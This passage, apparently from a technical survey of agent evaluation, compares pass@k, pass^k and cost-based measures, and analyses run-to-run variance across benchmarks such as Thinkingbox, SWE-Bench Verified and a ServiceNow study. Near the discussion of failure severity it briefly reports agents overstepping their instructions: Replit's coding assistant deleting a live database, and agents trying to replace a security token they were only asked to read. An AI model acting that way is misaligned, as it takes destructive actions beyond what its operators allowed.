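| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 (16.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 (20.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) |

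GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than one point apart on pass@1, and their confidence intervals almost coincide. Yet Kimi-K3 ranks first of all 18 models on pass@20 and Astra eleventh, while on pass^20 Astra ranks second and Kimi-K3 sixth. The order reverses because Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks, four fifths of the benchmark, and passed about 11 of 20 attempts at them on average. Astra had mixed results on only 129 tasks; it passed 231 every time and 147 never. Among these six models, 11 of the 15 pairs change order between pass@20 and the number of tasks passed every time.

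The ranking does not always reverse, even between models with different profiles. Opus 5 beats Astra on all three measures, with more tasks that it passed on every attempt and fewer that it failed on every attempt.

The reported pass^20 scores tend to be high because Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate. They chose it because the standard estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k passes, so it cannot distinguish between models on hard tasks. With 20 trials and k = 20, the standard estimate is the share of tasks passed in all 20 trials, shown in the last column. The plug-in estimate scores a task with 19 passes as 0.36. It adds 1.3 points to Astra's score and between 4 and 6 points to the scores of the four models from GPT-5.4 to Kimi-K3 that had more mixed results. The reversal between Astra and Kimi-K3 also appears with the standard estimate and is slightly larger.

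Opus 5's score of 47.53% does not fit the stated method. It is exactly 241 out of 507, which under the plug-in formula would mean that Opus 5 passed no task 16, 17, 18 or 19 times. That is hard to believe, since it averaged 12 passes out of 20 on the 160 tasks where it had mixed results. The figure is probably the share of tasks it passed all 20 times, entered in a column of plug-in estimates. Its true plug-in score would be higher, so it would still rank first, with a larger lead over Astra than the column shows.

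The choice of estimate reverses the order of one close pair. Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower reported pass^20 than Kimi-K3 (15.53% against 17.60%) but more tasks with a perfect record (70 against 68). A difference of two tasks is too small to settle which model is more consistent. Still, it is striking that Claude Opus 4.6 is level with Kimi-K3 on perfect records when its pass@1, at 32.09%, is little more than half of Kimi-K3's.

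*Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that rankings by pass@k become unstable as k approaches the number of trials, and here both are 20. The warning matters for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which are four tasks apart on pass@20. It matters much less for Kimi-K3 and Astra, which are 116 tasks apart on pass@20 and 163 apart on tasks solved in all 20 trials.

Faults outside the model can also affect the measures unequally. Li and colleagues count errors in the connection to the model as failed attempts. If such errors affected 1% of attempts at random, an otherwise flawless agent would lose one percentage point of pass@1 and 18 of pass^20, but its pass@20 would not noticeably change. Anyone comparing an agent that makes a dozen model calls per task with a workflow that makes two would have to watch for this, because the agent's extra calls give it more chances of an error.

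### A lead that disappears as k grows

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attempts at similar tasks outside the benchmark. Its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions task by task and found improvement in all five business areas, with gains ranging from 4 points in retail to 14.5 points in banking support.

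At pass@5 the difference was no longer clear, because its 95% interval included zero, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The trained version had higher pass^k estimates. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without adding many new ones. The coverage curves nearly meet at the lowest thresholds, and the trained version's curve is higher at the thresholds above them. The trained version is ahead or roughly level throughout, so the ranking does not reverse, but a reader who saw only pass@20 would conclude that the training had achieved nothing.

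An interval that includes zero is consistent with a modest gain or loss, and similar totals can hide changes on individual tasks. The trained version's pass rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. The original failed all 20 attempts on 54 tasks. The trained version also failed every attempt on 35 of these, but it passed the other 19 at least once. If the two pass@20 scores are as close as they appear, the trained version must also have failed every attempt on a similar number of tasks that the original solved at least once.

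In mathematics, two models can change order within pass@k alone. Dragoi and colleagues describe a pattern in which the trained model leads at small k and the base model overtakes it at large k. Their own experiments include a milder example, which compares two training methods, GRPO and KL-Cov, applied to the same base model and tested on calculus problems. GRPO has the higher pass@1 (59.66% vs. 58.55%) and solves more problems at least 20% of the time (66% vs. 62%). But KL-Cov solves more problems at least 80% of the time (56.33% vs. 48.67%), so the coverage curves must cross somewhere between those thresholds.

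### Closer contests in smaller experiments

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 73 aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, with three runs of each. A run succeeded if the model met every goal of the procedure without breaking a safety rule. Overall, gemini-3.5-flash passed 130 of its 219 runs (59.4%) and qwen3.7-max passed 129 (58.9%). But gemini-3.5-flash passed only 31 emergencies all three times, while qwen3.7-max passed 37. These totals imply that gemini-3.5-flash passed between 50 and 68 emergencies at least once, and qwen3.7-max between 46 and 55. So gemini-3.5-flash probably leads on pass@3 while trailing on pass^3, but the ranges overlap, so this isn't certain. The lead of qwen3.7-max in consistency also rests on a difference of six emergencies, each run three times.

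*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even narrower reversal. Its 284 programming tasks ask an agent to answer questions about a codebase, write tests or reorganize code, and each model had three attempts at each task. With mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent program, Claude Opus 4.7 scores higher than GPT-5.4 on pass@1 (38.94% to 38.00%) but lower on pass^3 (27.1% to 28.9%). Chance could account for both differences, since the margin of error on each pass@1 score is more than three points and the gap in pass^3 is about five tasks.

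Raghavendra and colleagues also ran the same models in different agent programs. When they ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, pass@1 rose from 38.00% to 43.49%, but pass^3 rose only from 28.9% to 29.2%, or about one task. Nearly all of the gain came on tasks that the model still failed at least once in three attempts. Switching Opus 4.7 to its maker's program, Claude Code, raised the two measures more evenly, adding about three points to pass@1 and two to pass^3. The software around a model can therefore change its average success and its consistency by different amounts, although the model still chose its own steps in all of these runs.

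## Matching the success measure to the way a system is deployed

When pass@k and pass^k rank two arms differently, the choice between them depends on how failures cause losses for the people who run or use the system. The rule below covers the common cases.

| How people use the system | What to compare |
|---|---|
| A verifier can pick out a good attempt, the operator can afford k attempts, and failed attempts leave no damage | pass@k, reduced for the verifier's errors |
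| Each request gets one attempt, and every failure costs about the same | pass@1, with each task weighted by how often it comes up |
| The same task recurs k times, and one failure forfeits the whole series | pass^k |
| Many instances of one type of task come up, and automation is worth having only if it handles all of them | Share of task types in which every instance passes |
| Someone can recognize likely failures in advance | Failures that remain after a person takes those requests, plus the cost of the person |
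| A few failures cost far more than the rest | Expected loss, with each kind of failure at its own cost |

### When the best of k attempts reaches the user

A system that makes ten attempts still delivers one result, and a verifier has to choose it. Real verifiers sometimes accept bad work. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the effect. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it, and let s be the chance that the verifier accepts it at all, right or wrong. If the system delivers one of the accepted attempts at random, and nothing when the verifier rejects them all, then:

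chance of delivering correct work = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. More attempts raise the second factor and leave the first unchanged, so the product of the two cannot exceed a/s.

Suppose an agent writes programs, and the tests accept every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones. On a task with p = 0.3, a is 0.3 and s is 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37, so the ceiling is a/s = 0.81. On a hard task with p = 0.05, the ceiling is only 0.34.

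| Task | Attempts (k) | pass@k | Delivers correct work | Delivers wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| | 3 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| | 10 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| p = 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | 3 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| | 10 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

Nearly all the programs on the hard task are bad, so even a verifier that lets through only one bad program in ten accepts mostly bad ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts the problem had needed.

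This limits the number of useful retries even when computing is free. Suppose the two tasks above are equally common, and a wrong delivery costs as much as a correct one earns. The best number of attempts is then six. After that, most of the easier tasks already have an accepted program, and further acceptances come mainly from the hard ones. If a wrong delivery costs twice as much as a correct one earns, a single attempt is best, and at three times as much, it is better not to use the system. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found similar limits with real programs. The study used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger test suite to establish which programs were correct. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero.

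The argument about weak and strong models applies equally to comparing an agent with a workflow. If 81% of an agent's accepted work is correct, no number of retries will make it as accurate as a workflow that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt.

Adding more reviewers may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that for a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight language models acting as judges accepted the answer. Choosing the most common answer from repeated attempts has a similar weakness. On another set of mathematics problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

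The operator also has to pay for failed attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines cost per success as total spending, including failed attempts, recovery and human review, divided by the number of successes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on business software at the company ServiceNow. With Claude Opus 4.6, an agent that typed commands succeeded on 78.7% of tasks at $1.22 per task, and one that clicked through web pages succeeded on 79.9% at $3.97. That is $1.55 and $4.97 per success, before any human review. Three attempts by the first agent cost less than one by the second, so comparing both at pass@3 would favor the more expensive one, and equal spending is a fairer basis for comparison than equal k.

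The last condition is that failed attempts leave no lasting changes. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts at their simulated business tasks and found that 43% had made an extra, unintended change to the records. Their software restores the records before the next attempt, but a real company's database keeps the changes. In 81% of the failures, the agent had called a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally, so a verifier that checked only for those two signs would have accepted the work.

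Retrying can cause damage. If a refund request times out, the refund may have gone through anyway, and a second request may pay the customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that agents created far fewer duplicates when they checked the records before retrying. Undoing a mistake is harder. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes several systems for reversing an agent's actions, one of which restores the agent's workspace but treats calls to outside services as irreversible.

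Pass@k therefore fits an agent that drafts code in an isolated copy much better than one that issues refunds. It is also useful in research. Milletarì and Kundu note that the gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that a model can produce but not consistently, which can justify further training. They add that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model will achieve after that training.

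### When every failure costs the same

A customer-service system usually gets one attempt at each request. If each failure costs the company $20 to fix, the expected loss over 1,000 requests is $20 × 1,000 × (1 − pass@1), provided the benchmark's mix of tasks matches real traffic. The expected loss doesn't depend on whether failures fall on the same tasks or different ones, or whether they arrive in clusters, because the expected number of failures is the sum of each request's chance of failing.

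In the earlier comparison, the agent has p = 0.7 on every task, while the workflow always passes 65% of the tasks and never passes the rest. The agent's failures cost the company $6,000 and the workflow's cost $7,000. The company is $1,000 worse off with the workflow, even though the workflow's pass^3 is nearly twice the agent's.

This is a serious objection to pass^k, and some of the usual arguments for the metric strengthen it. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* recommends pass^k because agents in production must succeed on the first attempt without supervision, but pass@1 is the metric that measures first-attempt success. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a blog guide, recommends pass^k for estimating how many requests will need a person. The agent in its example has a 70% success rate, so 30% of requests will need a person, and the agent's pass^3 of 34.3% is irrelevant to that estimate.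 Yao and colleagues, who proposed pass^k, kept pass@1 as their main metric for comparing agents.

### When one failure spoils the series

The objection applies only when each failure adds to the loss, which isn't always the case. Suppose a supplier performs the same task once a month under a contract and forfeits $10,000 if any of eight runs fails. If the task is equally likely to be any of those on the benchmark, the expected loss is $10,000 × (1 − pass^8), or about $9,400 with the agent above and $3,500 with the workflow. The loss from a customer who leaves after the first mistake also depends on pass^k, while the loss from one who leaves only after k failures in a row depends on pass@k.

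However, pass^k applies only when the series repeats the same task. If the eight requests are a random mix, the chance of getting all eight right depends only on pass@1, and the agent leads again, at 0.058 against the workflow's 0.032. Pass^k therefore suits a client with one recurring job better than a help desk where every caller wants something different, even if a single mistake would be equally serious for both.

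Another argument for consistency is fairness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. Customers who discover the difference will feel cheated, and the airline may face legal trouble. A fixed price per failure misses this harm, but pass^k doesn't measure it well either, because an agent that wrongly refused everyone would treat all customers alike and have a pass^k of zero.

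Where pass^k applies, someone still has to choose k. If every task has the same success probability p on each attempt, a pass^8 of 0.9 requires p to be about 0.987, or roughly one failure in 76 attempts. A pass^3 of 0.9 requires only 0.965, and a pass^20 of 0.9 requires 0.995. If the tasks differ, a system that always passes 90% of them and never passes the rest also has a pass^8 of 0.9. A contract that required only a pass^8 of 0.9 would therefore allow an overall failure rate anywhere from 1.3% to 10%.

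The number of trials, k, should match the number of times the deployed system will run the task. For a monthly job under a one-year contract, for example, k would be twelve. If the deployment has no such series of runs, k is arbitrary, and the choice of k can determine which configuration scores higher.

### Failures that someone can see coming

The better practical case for consistency is that predictable failures are cheaper. Suppose it costs $5 for a person to handle a request from the start and $20 to repair a failure. If the workflow's program can recognize the 350 requests in every 1,000 that it doesn't cover, it can send them straight to staff for $1,750, and nothing fails. The agent might fail on any request, so the company can either accept $6,000 in repairs for its 300 failures or pay someone $2 to check each result before it takes effect and $5 to redo each bad one, for a total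 of $3,500. The workflow is now cheaper either way, despite its lower pass@1.

Losses still add up in this example, but each failure causes a smaller loss, which a high pass^k doesn't guarantee. Rabanser and colleagues argue for an agent that fails on a "fixed, identifiable subset of tasks", and the subset has to be both fixed and identifiable. A workflow with no step for address changes can turn those requests away. One that always misreads a certain date format is just as consistent, but nobody can route the affected requests elsewhere until someone notices the pattern.

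Asking an agent how confident it is offers only limited help so far. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same research group maintains, scores how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The best of the 15 listed agents scores 0.75, and the most accurate, with a success rate of 80.0%, scores 0.54. The agents also gave these ratings after finishing the task, which is too late to stop an action such as sending money.

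### Ten instances of the same job

Pass^k measures whether a system succeeds in all k attempts at the same instance of a task, such as one customer's return of one water bottle. A company that automates returns wants to know whether the system can handle every return, across different customers and items. The guide to pass^k and Agarwal and colleagues do not clearly distinguish the two when they interpret the metric as success with several requests or users in a row.

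The two kinds of consistency can differ widely. Suppose that, in a set of ten returns, a workflow always handles the same nine and always fails on the tenth because the item was a gift. Its pass^10, averaged over the ten instances, is 0.9, but its chance of handling all ten is zero. For any ten instances, the chance of passing each of them once is at most the average chance of passing a single instance in all ten attempts, because the product of ten probabilities is at most the average of their tenth powers.

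Bechard and colleagues measured consistency across instances. Their ServiceNow benchmark has 33 task types, such as ordering a laptop or filtering a list of incidents. Each type has ten instances that require the same operation with different records and values. The table gives the average success rate and the share of task types in which the agent passed all ten instances.

| Model | Commands: success rate | Commands: all ten | Web pages: success rate | Web pages: all ten |
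|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.3% | 9.1% | 72.7% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 45.5% | 69.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 12.1% |

An agent that succeeds on nearly four tasks in five may still need supervision on most types of work. Average success rates also poorly predict how many types of work an agent can handle unsupervised. With commands, the average success rates of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 differ by less than four points, yet GPT-5.4 fully handled five times as many task types.

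Neither interface was more consistent with every model. Commands did much better with GPT-5.4 and Gemini, while web pages did slightly better with the two Claude models, and Bechard and colleagues claim no advantage for either. The Opus figures fit 13 of 32 types for commands and 15 of 31 for web pages, which suggests that a type or two dropped out of the calculation and that the difference is about two types. A third agent, limited to a menu of ready-made tools, did not pass all ten instances of any type with any model, largely because the menu lacked tools for 210 of the 330 tasks. All three are agentic configurations that differ in how they act on software, so the study does not show how a fixed workflow would perform.

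The failures were concentrated in certain types of task. If Opus had been equally likely to pass every instance, at 78.7%, it would have passed all ten in only about 9% of types. It did so more often, so its successes must have clustered by type. Across the four models, the command-typing agent passed all ten instances in 69.4% of cases for catalog orders and 55.0% for filling in forms, but it never did so in the categories that required reading or calculating a displayed value. A manager could therefore automate catalog orders while staff continue to handle charts.

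### What a count of successes leaves out

Every measure so far reduces an attempt to a pass or a fail. Rabanser and colleagues borrow a fuller description from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics between them:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of computing.
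- Robustness is how well performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

On Princeton's tracker, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)^2, averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 for a task that the agent always passes or always fails and 0 for one that it passes half the time. The score measures consistency separately from ability, so it can look odd when read alone. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than ten of the other 14.

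Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on a corrected part of τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose clearly, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. A choice based on pass^k can miss this weakness, because repeating a task with identical wording cannot reveal it. The study used one agent program per benchmark, so its results describe models and do not show whether a workflow would be more robust.

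They also argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it acts alone. The first claim is persuasive because the person who reviews an assistant's suggestions serves as the verifier. The second depends on how much harm the failures do. For example, a system that mislabels 10% of incoming emails may be worth running unattended.

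The most serious omission from single-success and consistency metrics is the severity of failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the harm from agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database against instructions.

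Pass-or-fail checks can miss harm. One agent in the ServiceNow study created two problem records when the task called for one, and it passed because the check required only a matching record. Another task was to read a security token, but agents using three of the four models tried to replace it.

A configuration can fail rarely and still have a high expected loss. Suppose one arm fails on 10% of requests at $20 each, an average loss of $2 per request. A second arm fails on only 5%, usually also at $20 each, but one in a hundred of its failures destroys records worth $10,000. Its average loss is about $6 per request. The second arm would still score higher on pass@1, and in a benchmark of 500 trials the expensive failure would have a 78% chance of never appearing.

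## Why repeated runs of one configuration differ, and how the variation is measured

Pass@k and pass^k would be equal if all trials of a task were identical. Trials differ for several reasons. The most familiar is that the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random. With the temperature set to 0, the model always takes the top-ranked token instead. Runs usually still differ at this setting, although experimenters often expect them to be identical.

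### Variation at temperature 0

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A language model ranks tokens using long chains of such additions. Companies that run models process requests from many users in one batch, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of addition depends on the shape of the batch. If two tokens are almost tied for the top rank, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model writes. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which says the main cause of the variation is server load, because batch size changes with it.

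Hardware can also change the results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy varied, especially for models that reason at length before answering, but using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic greatly reduced the variation. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models running on a local server gave exactly repeatable results at temperature 0. Customers of a commercial service don't have the same control over how a model is run.

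On questions with a single answer, scores usually vary little between runs. *MemCode* (2026) ran a question-answering system six times at temperature 0 on the same 1,540 questions, and the scores spanned only 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, the remaining variation affects the few items where the model's top two options are nearly tied. An agent makes many more choices per task, so it encounters more near-ties. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a baseline agent attempted the same 100 tasks twice at temperature 0 and passed 88 and then 91. Although the totals differ by only three, 15 outcomes changed. On the second run, the agent failed six tasks it had passed and passed nine it had failed.

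### Changing environments and simulated users

An agent's environment can also differ between trials. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) studied coding agents on Web-Bench, a set of 50 web projects with 20 tasks each. In the study's logs, an agent sometimes contacted a server that had not finished starting, received an error and took a different path to correct it. In other runs, a slow network made a step exceed its time limit, or the computer listed files in a different order and the agent edited different ones first.

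In two runs of the same model at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) had different first-attempt results. Yang and colleagues attribute all of these differences to noise, because the runs differed only in the feedback that the agent received after a failed first attempt. But Web-Bench skips the rest of a project once the agent fails a task twice. If feedback helps the agent pass a task on its second attempt, the agent can then attempt later tasks that it would otherwise have missed, so the feedback may have caused some of the differences. Projects with the extra feedback switched off in both runs provide better evidence of noise. In one of these projects, the agent completed half the tasks within two attempts in one run and none in the other, probably because an early failure ended the project.

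Simulated users, such as the customer in τ-bench, also add variation. In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a software developer who is either relaxed or mildly rude. The user's wording can change from trial to trial even when the goal and personality stay the same. Milletarì and Kundu count randomness in the user and the environment as part of the trial, so p is an average over all of it. Giving the user a fixed script would reduce the variation, but p would then describe the agent's success with that script only.

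### Sixty thousand attempts at real software repairs

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest set of measurements of this variation, using SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in real software. For each problem, an agent has to change the code so that a set of automated tests passes. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further on agentic coding) and the much larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds (programs that give a model its tools and manage its conversation), the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They ran each pairing of model and scaffold ten times at each of two temperatures, which produced 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an attempt.

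The table gives the mean success rate over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation across runs (±) in percentage points. The recommended temperatures were 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
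| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setting. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of an unchanged agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. A 2-point improvement between one run before a change and one run after it is therefore weak evidence that the change helped.

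Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairings. The standard deviation was higher in four of them, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of it, so these increases could be due to chance. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems.

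Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems in the nano-agent scaffold and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a difference far larger than the variation between repeated runs. The scaffolds differed in several ways, including the limit on tool calls, which was 500 in one and 100 in the other. Both let the model choose its steps, so the result doesn't compare an agent with a workflow.

Results varied substantially across repeated attempts. At its recommended temperature in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 in any setting was 24.9 points. DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 are 37.4 points apart, so the paper's introduction is wrong to describe 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance.

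### How small differences grow

A model generates each token based on the earlier ones, so one changed token alters the probabilities of all the later ones. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at the recommended temperature, about 0.5% of the way through the trajectory. At temperature 0, it was still only token 56.

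In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B began a repair to the web framework Django with 93 identical tokens. One then continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file without checking that it was the right one. The file was correct, but the run inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second run searched the whole directory and succeeded. The wider search may have led to a better understanding of the code, but with only one pair of runs, the failure could also have come from a separate, later mistake.

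Differences in wording between runs matter only if they eventually change what the agent does. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured differences in actions. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7, using tools to search for and read documents. Across the ten runs of a question, the models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions. Llama 3.1 70B's runs first diverged at the second action on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

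Bjarnason and colleagues argue that longer trajectories amplify the variation. This is plausible because each step can send the agent in a new direction. However, they do not compare tasks of different lengths, and an agent may also notice an early mistake and return to the path it would have taken.

### Splitting the variance of a benchmark score

A benchmark score can vary because trials of the same task turn out differently or because another set of tasks would have been easier or harder. Suppose an arm attempts M tasks N times each. Write V for the between-task variance of p, as before, and A for the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the mean score:

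variance of the mean = V/M + A/(MN)

A single pass or fail has variance p(1 − p). Averaging N independent trials of a task divides this by N, and averaging over M tasks then divides it by M, which gives the second term. The first term is the variance from choosing M tasks from a larger population. More trials shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from that population, which may not be true of a benchmark whose designers picked the tasks by hand.

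Both terms apply when estimating how an arm would perform on similar tasks, but only the second applies when estimating how it performs on these exact tasks. The run-to-run standard deviations in the SWE-Bench study come from the second term alone, because every run used the same 500 problems.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs implies that A, the average variance between runs on the same problem, is about 0.11. A and V, the variance in success rates across problems, always add up to pass@1 × (1 − pass@1), here 0.226, so V is also about 0.11. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error for these 500 problems from 1.5 points to about 0.5, but reduces the standard error for similar problems in general only from 2.1 points to 1.6.

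### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation expresses the same split as a single number:

intraclass correlation = V / (V + A)

It is the correlation between two trials of the same task. A value of 0 means p is the same on every task, and a value of 1 means the arm always passes some tasks and always fails the others. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the rough figures above give a value of about 0.5.

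Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the variation between runs with 64 trials per question. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% of attempts correctly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.304. GPT-5 with web search answered 44.2% correctly, with a correlation of 0.629. They interpret the higher correlation as greater reliability and advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation also rises.

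The intraclass correlation depends on the mix of tasks as well as the arm. An arm that succeeds with probability p = 0.95 on every task has a correlation of 0, although it rarely fails. If p is 0.95 on half the tasks and 0.05 on the rest, the correlation is 0.81, even though repeated trials of any one task vary as much as before.

Their own results on FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, show the problem with the advice. GPT-5 with web search was more accurate than GPT-4o with web search (77.3% against 63.5%), but its correlation was lower (0.50 against 0.74). Adding V to the square of pass@1 gives pass^2, the chance of succeeding twice in a row, which is about 0.69 for GPT-5 and 0.58 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 is better on both measures of success, but following the advice would count its lower correlation against it.

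The estimated correlation can also be too high when there are few trials. GPT-4o's correlation on the hardest GAIA questions was 0.428 with two trials per question and fell to 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate V from the spread of the observed task averages, which includes some noise from the trials. Subtracting A/N from the estimate of V corrects for this.

### Why repeats are not new tasks

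Treating every trial as a separate task is a common mistake that understates the uncertainty in the mean success rate. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with 20 simulated tasks, each with a success probability p drawn at random between 0 and 1, and 20 trials per task. The mean success rate is 0.4825. Treating all 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.025 and a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.53. Grouping the results by task gives a standard error of 0.073, nearly three times as large, and an interval of about 0.34 to 0.63.

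Running more trials makes this mistake worse. The incorrect standard error keeps shrinking toward zero because the calculation treats extra trials as extra tasks. The correct one would stay near 0.07 even with unlimited trials, because there are still only 20 tasks. The incorrect value of 0.025 understates the uncertainty about new tasks. It also slightly overstates the uncertainty about success on these 20 tasks, for which the standard error is 0.020.

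Mustahsan and colleagues print the incorrect formula, but the intervals in their results follow the correct approach. GPT-5 scored 44.2% on the hardest GAIA level, based on 1,664 trials of only 26 questions, and they report an interval from 28.1% to 60.4%. The printed formula would have given about 41.8% to 46.6%, an interval about one-seventh as wide and too narrow for a claim about similar questions.

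### How many tasks change between runs

In some experiments, all the variation comes from a minority of tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024) ran a coding agent six times on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software problems, and each run solved between 17.33% and 18.67% of them. The agent solved 32.67% of the problems at least once and failed the rest every time, so only about a third of the problems could have had results that varied between runs. No more than 17.33% could have been solved in every run, so at least 15% had mixed results.

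In other experiments, results differ between runs on many tasks. Podivilov and colleagues ran 32 combinations of a coding job and a simulated user five times each. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time and 16 had mixed results. Those 16 are half the benchmark, although the researchers describe the variation as concentrated in a small set. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), which tests agents on questions about the output of a scientific simulator, reports one agent whose result changed on 59% of the questions. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on a quarter of the tasks and Kimi-K3 on four fifths.

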